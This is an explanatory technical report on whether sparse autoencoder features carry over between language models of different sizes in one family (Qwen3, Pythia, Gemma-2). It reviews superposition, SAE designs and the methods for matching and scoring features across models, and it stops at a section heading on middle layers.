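# Whether sparse autoencoder features are shared across model sizes within one family

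## What it means for models of different sizes to share features

Developers usually release language models in families. The models in a family differ in size, but they are trained on closely related data and share a general design and a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the units (tokens) a model takes as input. For example, the Qwen3 family, which the Qwen Team released in 2025, has ordinary "dense" models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. To study a model's internal activity, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that breaks the activity into many thousands of components called features, each active on only a few tokens. People can label many of these features, such as one that fires on French text or one that fires on the names of months.

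Whether the features found in a small model also appear in larger models in the same family depends on what counts as the same feature. It also depends on how much of what an SAE finds reflects the model rather than the SAE itself.

### The residual stream and superposition

All the models discussed here are transformers, which keep one vector for each token and pass it from layer to layer. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector. The running total is called the residual stream. Its length is the model's hidden size, which is 2,048 in Qwen3-1.7B and 4,096 in Qwen3-8B.

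The individual numbers in a residual stream vector have no special meaning. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using word embeddings as the example and treating the residual stream the same way. Multiplying every vector by an invertible matrix, and undoing the multiplication in the weights that come next, gives a model with identical behaviour but completely different coordinates. So there is no reason to expect the 300th number in one model to be related to the 300th number in another, even if both have the same width. On their account, a feature is a direction in the space, and an activation vector is a sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present.

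An n-dimensional space can hold at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. A network can use these to store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always on, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was off 80% of the time, the network represented four of them as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it represented all five, arranged in a pentagon.

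Features with overlapping directions interfere, since each partly looks like the others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features, each on with probability p, share a single number h, equal to the first feature minus the second. A decoder that reads positive h as the first feature and negative h as the second goes wrong only when both are on, which happens with probability p². It recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 99% when p is 0.01. A linear decoder recovers at most 50%, however rare the features are. This is why sparse autoencoders rely on sparsity and have a nonlinear step in their encoder.

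Superposition also gives a reason to expect sharing across sizes. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a small network may act as a noisy simulation of a much larger, sparser one. If two models in a family approximate the same large sparse network, they should have many features in common, and the narrower model should have more interference or fewer of the rare features. This conjecture comes from toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real ones.

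### Following one vector through an SAE

An SAE has one hidden layer, much wider than the vector it takes in. In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, the encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of feature activations f, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation of x:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

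Each column of W_dec is the decoder direction of one feature, and the full set of features is the dictionary. Training pushes x̂ towards x while keeping most entries of f at zero. The function σ determines which features are active, and two versions of it are relevant here.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use TopK, which keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. (Their encoder also subtracts a bias from x first, a small difference from the equations above.) Since k fixes the number of active features directly, the only thing left to minimise is the squared error between x and x̂. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use JumpReLU, which gives every feature its own learned threshold θ:

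$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = z\,H(z-\theta)$$

H is 1 when its argument is positive and 0 when it is negative, so a value above the threshold passes through unchanged and a value below it becomes 0. The training loss adds a penalty proportional to the number of active features.

Whether a feature counts as "on" for a given token depends partly on whether the SAE was designed to use TopK or JumpReLU. Suppose four features have the values 3.0, 0.4, 0.3 and −0.8. TopK with k = 2 keeps 3.0 and 0.4, while JumpReLU with every threshold at 0.5 keeps only 3.0. If the values are instead 3.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.7, TopK still keeps two, but JumpReLU keeps all four.

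*Qwen-Scope* (2026), one of the released sets of Qwen3 dictionaries, includes an SAE for Qwen3-1.7B with 32,768 features and k = 50. When the model processes the word "March" in a sentence about the calendar, the residual stream at a given layer is a vector of 2,048 numbers. The encoder takes the dot product of that vector with each of its 32,768 rows and adds a bias, which gives one score per feature. TopK keeps the fifty highest scores. The decoder multiplies each of the fifty matching columns, also 2,048 numbers long, by its score and adds the results together with a final bias. If the SAE works well, the sum is close to the original vector, and one of the fifty features may be one that fires on month names.

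For the same sentence, Qwen3-8B produces a vector of 4,096 numbers, and the matching dictionary has 65,536 features. A month feature in that dictionary, if one exists, is a direction with 4,096 entries. The cosine of the angle between two directions is the usual test of whether they agree, but it is undefined for vectors with different numbers of entries.

### Four claims under one word

Researchers call a feature "universal" when they find it in more than one model, and the word covers at least four claims that need different evidence.

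In the loosest sense, models of different sizes share a feature if each has a feature for the same concept. For example, a researcher might read the texts that most strongly activate a feature in the small model, label it "months", and find a feature in the large model that fits the same label. But different features can fit the same label. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet the explanation "stop" scored highly for it. A feature in a larger model that fires on every "stop" would get the same label, even though it responds to a wider range of text.

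A stricter claim is that matched features fire on the same tokens. Researchers can check this by running the same text through both models and correlating the two features' activations token by token. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) call features that pass this kind of test "correlated features."

The geometric claim is about how features are arranged relative to one another. For example, the direction for "March" might be near "April" and far from "sadness" in both models, even if the directions themselves have nothing in common. Lan and colleagues cite earlier work that found the month features arranged in a circle in GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Llama-3 8B. They reserve the term "analogous features" for correlated features that also sit in similarly arranged spaces, and their results show that correlation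 alone does not guarantee a similar arrangement. A set of pairs with an average activation correlation around 0.6 could score only 0.03 on SVCCA, a measure of how well two sets of paired vectors line up after the best linear transformations, where 1 is perfect. Bad pairing may explain part of the low score. For one pair of layers in the Pythia family, the score rose from 0.03 to 0.35, still far below 1, once they removed cases where several features were matched to the same partner.

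The last claim is that matched features have the same causal role in each model. If this is true of a month feature, suppressing it should make both the small model and the large one worse at predicting month names. Correlation alone cannot show this, because a network can carry information that its later layers never use. Two sibling models could both have a readable month direction while only one of them uses it. Shi and colleagues separate six levels of claim about a feature, from "the activations contain information about it" up to a full account of the computation, and they place recovering a direction below showing by intervention that it changes the model's behaviour.

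Lan and colleagues use an earlier distinction between strong universality (models trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits) and weak universality (they learn similar functions, but the implementations may vary a lot), and they place their own work in the weak category. That seems right for most work that compares dictionaries, because finding that two sets of features fire alike or have a similar layout doesn't show whether they play the same causal role in their models.

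### Features of the model and features of the SAE

So far "feature" has meant both a direction that the model's computation depends on and a hidden unit in the SAE, a second network trained afterwards to compress the model's activations. Ideally the two coincide. When a feature from a small model has no match in a larger model's dictionary, the larger model may lack it, or its SAE may have failed to learn it.

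Features can easily fail to match because of the SAE rather than the models. In an October 2026 comparison, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* kept the model fixed and varied the SAE's sparsity setting, which is how many features it could use at once. The paper counted two features as matched when the cosine of their decoder directions was at least 0.7. For the model it labels "Gemini", it found matches for 76% of features in a dictionary of 512, 72% in one of 4,096 and 50% in one of 32,768. Some of the failures to match may be due to the random starting point of SAE training rather than the sparsity setting, but none can be due to a difference between models, because the model was the same throughout.

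Within a series of models that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup, Gao and colleagues found that larger models need larger SAEs to reach the same reconstruction error when k is fixed. A dictionary of a given width is therefore less complete for a larger model. Lan and colleagues compared dictionaries of equal width in both the Pythia and Gemma-2 families, so the larger model's dictionary probably left out more. *Qwen-Scope* makes each dense model's dictionary sixteen times its hidden size, which is more sensible, but a fixed ratio may not make dictionaries equally complete either. Some features also die during training, meaning they stop firing permanently. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of features die when they took no countermeasures, and 7% in their largest SAE when they did.

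Good scores on the usual tests do not rule out these failures. Shi and colleagues report that Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs whose directions could barely move from their random initial values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Gao and colleagues point out that a very wide dictionary with only one active feature per token could in principle reconstruct everything by scattering its directions densely through the activation space, without capturing any structure.

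Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of "feature": any function of the input, any property that a human can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron. They wrote their paper with the third definition in mind but were not strongly attached to it. That definition is awkward for comparing models of different sizes because it assumes that large enough networks dedicate neurons to the same properties, which is close to the question in dispute.

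### What a family holds fixed

Comparing models within one family removes some of the reasons two models might differ. Because they share a tokenizer, both models receive the same tokens, and researchers can match their activations token by token. Both also had the chance to learn the same concepts if they were trained on the same data.

Pythia, a family of research models from EleutherAI, comes closest to varying only size. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained every model from 70 million to 12 billion parameters on the same text in the same order. Hidden size grows from 512 to 5,120. The number of layers grows from 6 to 36 overall, but the 410-million-parameter model has 24 layers while the 1-billion-parameter model has only 16. The learning rate also falls from 10 × 10⁻⁴ in the smallest model to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ in the largest, so size is not the only difference between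 the models.

The Qwen3 models were trained less uniformly. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), they share a tokenizer, a corpus of about 36 trillion tokens and a three-stage pre-training process, but the Qwen Team chose the learning rate and batch size separately for each model. The layer and embedding entries in the table come from that report. The hidden sizes come from *Qwen-Scope* and from *Do Pretraining Optimizer Gains Transfer to KL Distillation?* (2026), which used several Qwen3 models in its experiments.

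| Model | Layers | Hidden size | Same matrix for input and output embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28 | 1,024 | yes |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 2,048 | yes |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 2,560 | yes |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 4,096 | no |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 5,120 | no |

The 0.6B and 1.7B models have the same depth, number of attention heads and treatment of embeddings, which makes them the best pair for isolating the effect of width. The 4B and 8B models differ in their embeddings as well as in width. The Qwen Team trained the smaller instruction-tuned models partly to imitate larger ones, which could make the models similar for a reason that has little to do with what models of different sizes learn on their own. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) supplies dictionaries for instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, while *Qwen-Scope* supplies them for the base versions.

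Models in one family share a tokenizer and most of their training data, so their features should be more likely to match than those of unrelated models. A failure to match within a family is therefore stronger evidence against universality than a failure between unrelated models, and a match is weaker evidence for universality.

### What depends on the answer

Building and labelling a dictionary for a large model takes a lot of work. Gao and colleagues trained their 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4 on 40 billion tokens, and labelling the features is a further step. If features carry over from a small model to a large one, much of this work needs doing only once, on the small model.

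How much work on one model can be reused on another depends on which of the four claims is true. A label can be reused only if the matched features fire on the same tokens. Reusing a probe, a simple classifier that detects some property from the activations, requires a way to translate vectors of one length into vectors of another. Reusing a steering vector, which is added to the residual stream to change what the model writes, requires that translation and also requires the direction to have the same effect in both models. Lan and colleagues suggest that steering vectors may transfer in this way if the feature spaces are alike. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) lists steering, circuit analysis and model editing among the methods that use SAE features, so there is already a good deal to transfer.

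Researchers have drawn three different conclusions about whether models in one family share features. Some argue that the models share a feature space, meaning that they arrange many of their features in much the same way even where the individual features differ. Others focus on transfer and argue that a learned linear map from one model's residual stream to another's can carry features across, whether or not two separately trained dictionaries agree. Sceptics reply that dictionaries vary so much between training runs on a single model that we can learn little from comparing individual features between models.

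## How features are matched when two models differ in width

All three conclusions depend on how researchers match features in one model to features in another. Matching is fairly easy within a single model, because two dictionaries for the same layer have decoder directions in the same coordinates, and researchers can take the cosine between them. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask did this with dictionaries of different widths for GPT-2 small. One feature in a dictionary of 1,536 features had a cosine of 0.99 with a feature in a dictionary of 768, and both fired strongly on the word "with". They used decoder directions rather than encoder directions because training shapes an encoder direction partly to avoid interference from other features, while the decoder direction determines what the feature adds downstream.

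The cosine between two features' vectors is undefined when the models differ in width, as Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B do. It is easy to give the vectors the same number of dimensions, but their cosine still isn't meaningful unless the models are aligned. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a fixed random projection for each model, which roughly preserves the distances among that model's own vectors. These projections don't align the models with each other, so the method has to learn the alignment afterwards.

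Feature directions can't be compared directly even between models of equal width, because each model's axes are arbitrary. If someone randomly rotated a residual stream of width 2,048 and adjusted the weights to compensate, the cosine between a feature and its own rotated copy would typically have a magnitude of about 0.02. A low cosine between unaligned models is therefore no evidence that their features differ. Researchers have to compare something other than directions, or map the directions into a common space first.

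### Firing on the same tokens

The most common method is to correlate activations token by token, which ignores directions. For feature i of the first model, with activation f_i(t) on token t, and feature j of the second, with activation g_j(t), the Pearson correlation is

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\sum_t (f_i(t)-\bar f_i)(g_j(t)-\bar g_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (f_i(t)-\bar f_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (g_j(t)-\bar g_j)^2}}$$

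Lan and colleagues take this approach from Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, an Anthropic study of one-layer transformers.

As an example, take the six tokens "March was wet April brought spring". A month feature in the small model has activations (3, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0), and a candidate partner in the large model has (6, 0, 0, 3, 0, 1). The means are 0.83 and 1.67. The products of the deviations add up to 15.67, and the squared deviations add up to 8.83 and 29.33, so

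$$r = \frac{15.67}{\sqrt{8.83 \times 29.33}} \approx 0.97$$

Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so it doesn't matter that the large model's activations are about twice as big. The weak activation on "spring" lowers the correlation slightly. If the large model's SAE had a threshold that removed that activation, the correlation would rise to 0.99 with no change in either model.

The method needs shared token positions, which models in one family have because they share a tokenizer. For models with different tokenizers, *SharedSAE* (2026) cuts the two token streams into paired windows that decode to the same text and reads each model's activation at the last token of its window. The two networks need nothing else in common, so researchers can also compare models with different architectures. Wang, Ge and colleagues used SAEs to compare transformers with Mambas and reported that most features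 are similar in the two.

A high correlation between two features' activations does not show that their directions correspond. This is hard to check between language models of different widths, but some vision-language models place images and text in one space, where researchers can measure both correlation and direction. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) found image and text features, for concepts such as baseball and policeman, that fired together on matching pairs but pointed in well-separated directions, with cosine distances of 0.42 and 0.50 (cosine similarities of 0.58 and 0.50).

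Pearson correlation is also sensitive to extreme values. Two unrelated features with activations (3, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0, 0, 5, 0) have a correlation of −0.48. If both have an activation of 50 on a seventh token, the correlation becomes 0.99. Tokens that mark the beginning or end of a text are the obvious source of such values. Lan and colleagues discarded any pair in which a feature had such a token, a space, a new line or common punctuation among its five strongest activations, and their similarity scores rose a lot. They suggest that a model gathers information about nearby words at these positions, so a feature that fires on the "!" after a name may concern names, while one that fires on the "!" after "ate" may concern food.

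### Rare features and short samples

Most SAE features fire rarely, so a short sample may contain only a few activations of each. Lan and colleagues used 30,000 tokens for their main Pythia comparison and 22,500 for Gemma. One of the Pythia-70m dictionaries they used, from EleutherAI, keeps 16 of its 32,768 features active on each token, so an average feature fires on about 15 of the 30,000 tokens, and many will fire less often.

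A feature that fires on one in 10,000 tokens has roughly a 10% chance of never firing in a sample of 22,500, which leaves its correlation undefined, and a 24% chance of firing exactly once. If it fires once and a feature in the other model fires only on that same token, their correlation is exactly 1, whatever the two features represent. If the other feature fires equally strongly on m tokens, including that one, the correlation is about 1/√m, or 0.5 for four tokens. In a typical dictionary, dozens of features are active on any given token, so a search for the best partner has a good chance of finding one of these accidental matches.

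Accidental matches should become less common with more text. Lan and colleagues repeated one comparison with 90,000 tokens and got similar results, except at one layer, which they treat as an outlier. But they measured similarity scores for large sets of features, and those scores can stay stable while many individual pairings change. It takes ten million tokens to see about a hundred activations of a feature that fires once in 100,000 tokens.

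### Best matches and one-to-one matches

After computing a correlation for every possible pair, researchers need a rule for choosing partners. Under best match, each feature in the small model takes the partner with the highest correlation:

$$j^*(i) = \arg\max_j \, r_{ij}$$

Several features can have the same best match in the other model, and the result depends on which model the search starts from. Bussmann and Leask point out the same asymmetry for cosine similarity. Searching from their dictionary of 1,536 features into the one with 768 gives 1,536 best-match scores, and searching the other way gives 768.

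One-to-one matching uses each partner at most once, but there is more than one way to do it. Suppose small-model features A and B have these correlations with large-model features X and Y:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Best match pairs features A and B from one model with the same feature, X, in the other. A greedy one-to-one rule takes the highest correlation first, so it pairs A with X and leaves B with Y at a correlation of 0.20. The one-to-one assignment with the highest total correlation pairs A with Y and B with X, and both pairs have correlations of at least 0.80. If the threshold for a match is 0.7, the greedy rule finds one shared feature and the highest-total assignment finds two.

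Lan and colleagues mostly removed the many-to-one pairings from their best matches. They also tried the greedy rule, which they say appeared to work well. For layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 5 of Pythia-160m, removing punctuation and similar cases left 8,170 of 32,768 features. Removing many-to-one pairings then left 4,796, so any similarity score for that layer pair describes about 15% of the dictionary.

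Neither rule works well when the two models' features differ in level of detail. Suppose the small model has one feature that fires on all twelve month names, and the large model has a separate feature for each month. If the months are equally common and all the activations equally strong, the broad feature correlates with each narrow one at only 1/√12, or about 0.29. A researcher with a threshold of 0.7 would record the month feature as missing from the large model, even though the twelve narrow features together contain the same information.

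### Choosing which layers to compare

Models of different sizes often have different numbers of layers, and a feature may appear relatively earlier in one than in the other. The simplest approach is to compare layers at the same relative depth, such as layer 14 of 28 with layer 18 of 36. Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B both have 28 layers, so this means comparing layers with the same number.

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) matched layers by comparing their activations. They fixed a layer in the smaller model, ran a small sample of text through both models, and chose the layer in the larger model whose activations had the highest SVCCA score. Layer 3 of 6 in Pythia-70m matched layer 4 of 12 in Pythia-160m, which is much earlier in relative depth. In Gemma-2 the relative depths were nearly equal, with layer 20 of 26 in the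 2B model matching layer 33 of 42 in the 9B model. Relative depth is therefore a reasonable first guess for the matching layer, but it can be inaccurate.

Lan and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other, and found that one layer can resemble several layers in the other model. Comparing every pair avoids missing a feature because of a poor choice of layer, but it also creates a selection effect. Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m have 55 layer pairs even without the first layer of each, and the best of 55 scores will be higher than a typical one by luck alone. A researcher who reports the best layer pair should therefore compare its score with the best of 55 chance scores.

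### Translating directions with a stitch

Another approach is to make the cosine possible. A stitch is an affine map, usually learned by predicting one model's activations from the other's on the same tokens. If it sends a small-model vector h to Ph + b, then adding a multiple a of decoder direction w to h changes the output by

$$\big(P(h + a\,w) + b\big) - (Ph + b) = a\,Pw$$

The bias b cancels, so the translated direction is Pw. It has as many entries as the large model's own decoder directions w′_j, and the ordinary cosine applies:

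$$c_{ij} = \frac{(Pw_i)\cdot w'_j}{\lVert Pw_i\rVert\,\lVert w'_j\rVert}$$

Chen and colleagues derive this rule for moving a whole dictionary from one model to another. Encoder directions need a second map in the opposite direction, which takes the large model's vector down to the small model's width so that the original encoder can take it as input.

The small model's width limits how high these cosines can be. As Chen and colleagues note, the transferred directions span a space with no more dimensions than the small model has. Between Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, they would span at most 2,048 of 4,096 dimensions. A random direction in the large model has on average half its squared length inside that subspace, so its cosine with any transferred direction can be at most about √0.5, or 0.71. The large model's real features aren't random, and those that the small model shares may lie mostly inside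 the subspace. Still, a cutoff of 0.7, common within a single model, could be much stricter after stitching.

Errors in the stitch may also cause a low cosine. The usual training loss is the average squared error over tokens. A feature that fires once in 100,000 tokens contributes almost nothing to that average, so the stitch can map its direction to the wrong place while barely increasing the loss. And if two directions usually appear together in the training text, the data does little to determine where the stitch should map each one.

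### Comparing directions through the vocabulary

Models that share a tokenizer have a common space because they all score the same vocabulary of tokens. Each model's unembedding matrix, W_U, produces these scores, or logits, from the final residual stream vector. Multiplying a feature's decoder direction w by this matrix gives a vector v = W_U w, whose entries are roughly how much the feature would raise or lower each token's score if it acted directly on the output. This vector has the same length in both models, whatever their widths, so researchers can take the cosine similarity between v from one model and v′ from the other. Two features that both raise the scores of "April" and "May" should have a high cosine similarity.

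Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) used this method in *Steering Without Breaking* on language models that generate text by repeatedly refining all positions at once. The cosine was only 0.08 between two models with the same architecture and data but different training losses. Between a 124-million-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter one, with different architectures but losses from the same family, it averaged 0.23 and reached a maximum of 0.54. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the training objective matters more than the architecture. If that's right, it is encouraging for comparisons within a model family, where the objective is usually the same. But an average of 0.23 is hard to interpret on its own, because features may share a tendency to raise common tokens and lower rare ones, which would increase the cosine between unrelated features. Adding the same amount to every logit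 also changes the cosine without changing the model's predictions, but subtracting each list's mean first prevents this.

The method works best for late layers. A feature in an early or middle layer may act mainly through the layers after it, and multiplying by the unembedding skips those layers. Some important features barely affect the logits directly, so their vocabulary lists are mostly noise. In GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues found two features whose decoder directions lie largely where the unembedding has almost no effect. Earlier work had linked features like these to the model's confidence rather than to which token it predicts.

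Chen and colleagues also use a measure that combines firing with effect on the output. On each token they multiply the feature's activation by its logit weight for the next token, and they correlate these products across the two models:

$$s_i(t) = f_i(t)\, v_{i,\,\mathrm{next}(t)}$$

This measure is called attribution correlation. In the six-token example, suppose every logit weight is 0.5, except that the large model's feature has a weight of −0.5 on the token after "April". The products are then (1.5, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0) and (3, 0, 0, −1.5, 0, 0.5). Their correlation is 0.44, down from 0.97 for the activations, because the two features push the prediction in opposite directions after "April". Attribution correlation reflects the features' role in the model more closely than activation correlation does, but it covers only their direct effect on the output and doesn't involve intervening on either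 feature.

### Scoring the arrangement of matched features

The methods so far score one pair of features at a time. SVCCA and RSA take a set of already matched pairs and measure whether the set as a whole is arranged similarly in both models. Lan and colleagues put the small model's decoder directions in the rows of a matrix X and those of their partners in the larger model in the same rows of a matrix Y. The matrices must have the same number of rows but can have different numbers of columns, so the models can differ in width.

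SVCCA first applies a singular value decomposition to each matrix, X = U_X S_X V_Xᵀ and Y = U_Y S_Y V_Yᵀ, and keeps the k columns of U_X and U_Y that account for the most variation. It then looks for weightings a and b of those columns that make the two sides correlate as strongly as possible:

$$\rho = \max_{a,b}\ \mathrm{corr}\big(U_{X,k}\,a,\ U_{Y,k}\,b\big)$$

It repeats this for further weightings, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the top correlations. Rotating or stretching either space within the directions the method keeps does not change the score. This makes the method suitable for models with unrelated axes, but two arrangements can get a perfect score even if the distances within them are quite different.

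The SVCCA score depends heavily on the number of features. If X has 24 rows and 512 columns and nobody discards any directions, the columns can be combined to produce any pattern across the 24 rows. The same is true of Y, so SVCCA would be 1 for any pairing, even a random one. Discarding directions prevents this, but small sets still score higher by chance. For layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 5 of Pythia-160m, Lan and colleagues got an average score of 0.05 from randomly shuffled pairs of 228 time-related features and 0.15 from shuffled pairs of 24 emotion features.

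RSA compares distances. It computes the distance between every two features within each model, then takes the Spearman correlation between the two lists of distances, which depends only on their order:

$$D_{ij}(X) = \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert, \qquad \mathrm{RSA} = \mathrm{Spearman}\big(D(X),\,D(Y)\big)$$

Suppose "March" and "April" are 0.5 apart in the small model, while "sadness" is 1.3 from "March" and 1.4 from "April". If the corresponding distances in the large model are 0.7, 1.2 and 1.3, the distances rank in the same order, so RSA is 1. Rotating a space or scaling it evenly leaves RSA unchanged, but stretching it in one direction can change the order of the distances.

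RSA works less well on high-dimensional dictionaries because most features are nearly perpendicular to one another. Two perpendicular unit vectors are √2 (about 1.41) apart. For random directions in 2,048 dimensions, distances typically differ from that value by only 0.016, so their ordering depends mostly on tiny differences. This may partly explain why Lan and colleagues got much lower scores from RSA than from SVCCA. For both measures, how far a score exceeds chance is easier to interpret than the score itself.

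### How much agreement chance produces

For cosines, there is a simple estimate of chance. The cosine between a fixed direction and a random one in d dimensions has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d, and it is close to normally distributed when d is large. The largest of M independent draws from a normal distribution is about √(2 ln M) standard deviations above the average. The best cosine that a feature should find by luck among M random directions is therefore about

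$$c_{\max} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln M}{d}}$$

For the Qwen3-1.7B dictionary, with M = 32,768 and d = 2,048, the formula gives √(20.8/2,048), or about 0.10. For Qwen3-8B, with twice as many features and twice the width, it gives about 0.07. For a dictionary of 32,768 features in Pythia-70m, with a width of 512, it gives about 0.20. The formula slightly overestimates the maximum at these sizes. A cosine of 0.2 is therefore about the chance level in Pythia-70m but about twice the chance level in Qwen3-1.7B.

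A cosine well above this level can still fall short of a match, because real dictionaries aren't random. For a feature that fires on "make sure", Bussmann and Leask found that the three closest neighbours in the smaller dictionary had cosines of 0.35, 0.30 and 0.30, while the formula gives about 0.13 for 768 directions in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions. The closest was a feature for words like "suggest" and "note", and another concerned protection and security. They call their cutoff of 0.7 somewhat arbitrary, but they tested it by adding features from the larger dictionary to the smaller one, one at a time. Of the 657 features at or below 0.7, 628 reduced the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error, which suggests that it lacked them. Of the 879 above 0.7, 598 increased the error.

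Two features can have a cosine near 1 and still get different labels. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared SAEs trained on text embeddings of machine learning papers and of astronomy papers, and found ten pairs of features with cosines above 0.95 and an average activation similarity of 0.91, but little overlap in meaning. The labels seem to be the weaker evidence here, since a feature's strongest examples in astronomy papers will look different from its strongest examples in machine learning papers.

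Correlations and arrangement scores need to be compared with chance levels found by experiment, usually by shuffling the pairs and computing the score again. Lan and colleagues shuffled within groups of related features, for example pairing calendar features with other calendar features at random. This test is demanding because two models wouldn't pass it merely by keeping calendar words in one region. They also compared each group with randomly chosen sets of features of the same size. For the general comparison between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, they ran only ten shuffles, at one layer pair, because of the computing time. Ten shuffles can show that random pairs score close to zero, but counting how many of them reach the real score cannot establish a p-value below 0.05.

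When firing rates vary, shuffling often pairs a common feature with a rare one, and the difference in rates alone keeps their correlation low. A frequency-matched control gives each feature a random partner that fires about as often as its real one. Lan and colleagues didn't match their shuffles this way. A chance level for best-match correlations should also include the search, since the best of 32,768 candidates will correlate more strongly than a single random one. One way to do this is to run different texts through the two models, line up the tokens as if the texts were the same, and search for best matches again. Any high correlations that result come from firing rates and patterns such as firing early in a text.

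The last control checks whether two models could appear to share features merely because they process the same text. An SAE can find interpretable features even in a transformer with random weights, because the words in the input are sparse. Most of these features are simple ones that fire on a single token. Lan and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of Pythia-70m with random weights everywhere except the embedding layer. These SAEs reconstructed activations almost as well as SAEs trained on the real model, with an average explained variance of 0.71 against 0.75. When features were matched between the two sets of SAEs, only about 1% of pairs passed the filters, and those pairs had very low SVCCA and RSA scores.

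That 1% is not directly comparable with the 20–30% of pairs that survived between the publicly released Pythia dictionaries, because the SAEs in the control had about a hundredth as much training data. With SAEs of that quality, only 2–4% of pairs survived even when both models were trained. The low similarity scores are therefore better evidence than the low survival rate. The control also compares a random model with a trained one. Matching a small random model with a large random one would test more directly what the text contributes, since any features they shared would have to come from the text or the SAEs.

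Researchers use the same-model baseline to estimate how much agreement to expect when two models share their features, since these controls provide little information about that. The baseline is the match rate between two SAEs trained on one model from different random seeds.

| Method | What it tests | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of decoder directions, unaligned | Whether two features in the same model write the same direction | Anything between models with different widths or unrelated axes |
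| Activation correlation | Whether two features fire on the same tokens | Whether they have corresponding directions or the same effect; unreliable for rare features in short samples |
| Cosine after a stitch | Whether a learned linear map sends one direction onto the other | Whether a low score comes from the features or from the map, which cannot reach all of the wider space |
| Cosine through the unembedding | Whether two features directly raise and lower the same tokens | Effects that pass through later layers or barely change the logits directly |
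| Attribution correlation | Whether two features have similar direct effects on the next token in the same places | Indirect effects, or what happens when someone changes the feature |
| SVCCA on matched pairs | Whether a linear transformation can line up the two sets of directions | Whether each individual pair is right, or whether distances agree |
| RSA on matched pairs | Whether distances between features have the same order in both models | Much about features that are nearly perpendicular, whose distances are almost equal |

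## The view that models of different sizes share a feature space

Lan and colleagues make the fullest case that models in one family share a feature space, though they claim only partial similarity. They hypothesize that "there are many similar features universally found across SAEs", that each SAE also has features of its own, and that the similar features form subspaces arranged in similar ways in different models. In the 2025 revision, they claim that "LLMs learn weakly universal features" and that SAEs can capture these features and the relations among them, though not consistently. They also changed the 2024 title, *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*, to one that refers only to quantifying universality.

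Their evidence is stronger than a list of matching labels because they pair features by which tokens activate them, then score the pairs by their decoder directions, which play no part in the pairing. If the two models arranged their features in unrelated ways, the SVCCA score for these pairs would be close to the score for random pairs.

### Results for Pythia and Gemma-2

Apart from the first layer of each model, almost every pair of layers from Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m scored higher than random pairing on both SVCCA and RSA, with p-values of 0.01 or less. Neither model's first layer matched any layer of the other model, and Lan and colleagues suggest that the first layers may contain few meaningful features.

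Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B are a harder test than Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, because they differ in size by a factor of about four rather than about two. Lan and colleagues got an SVCCA score of 0.70 between layer 11 of the smaller Gemma model and layer 21 of the larger one, against 0.009 for random pairs. The RSA score was much lower, at 0.195, but random pairs scored only 0.0004.

Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Convergence*, studied the same two Gemma-2 models and got similar numbers. With one-to-one matching by the greedy rule, SVCCA peaked at 0.73, between layer 14 of the 2B model and layer 19 of the 9B model, and RSA peaked at 0.22. When several features could share a partner, the SVCCA peak fell only to 0.69. The lowest SVCCA score for matched features was about 0.30, while random pairs averaged between 0.005 and 0.034.

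The agreement between the two papers shows that the result is repeatable but doesn't independently confirm it, because Son and colleagues deliberately followed the earlier method on models that Lan and colleagues also tested. The two pairs also have size ratios of only about two and four, which don't cover the range within a family like Qwen3, where the 14B model has more than twenty times as many parameters as the 0.6B model.

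### The middle layers agree most

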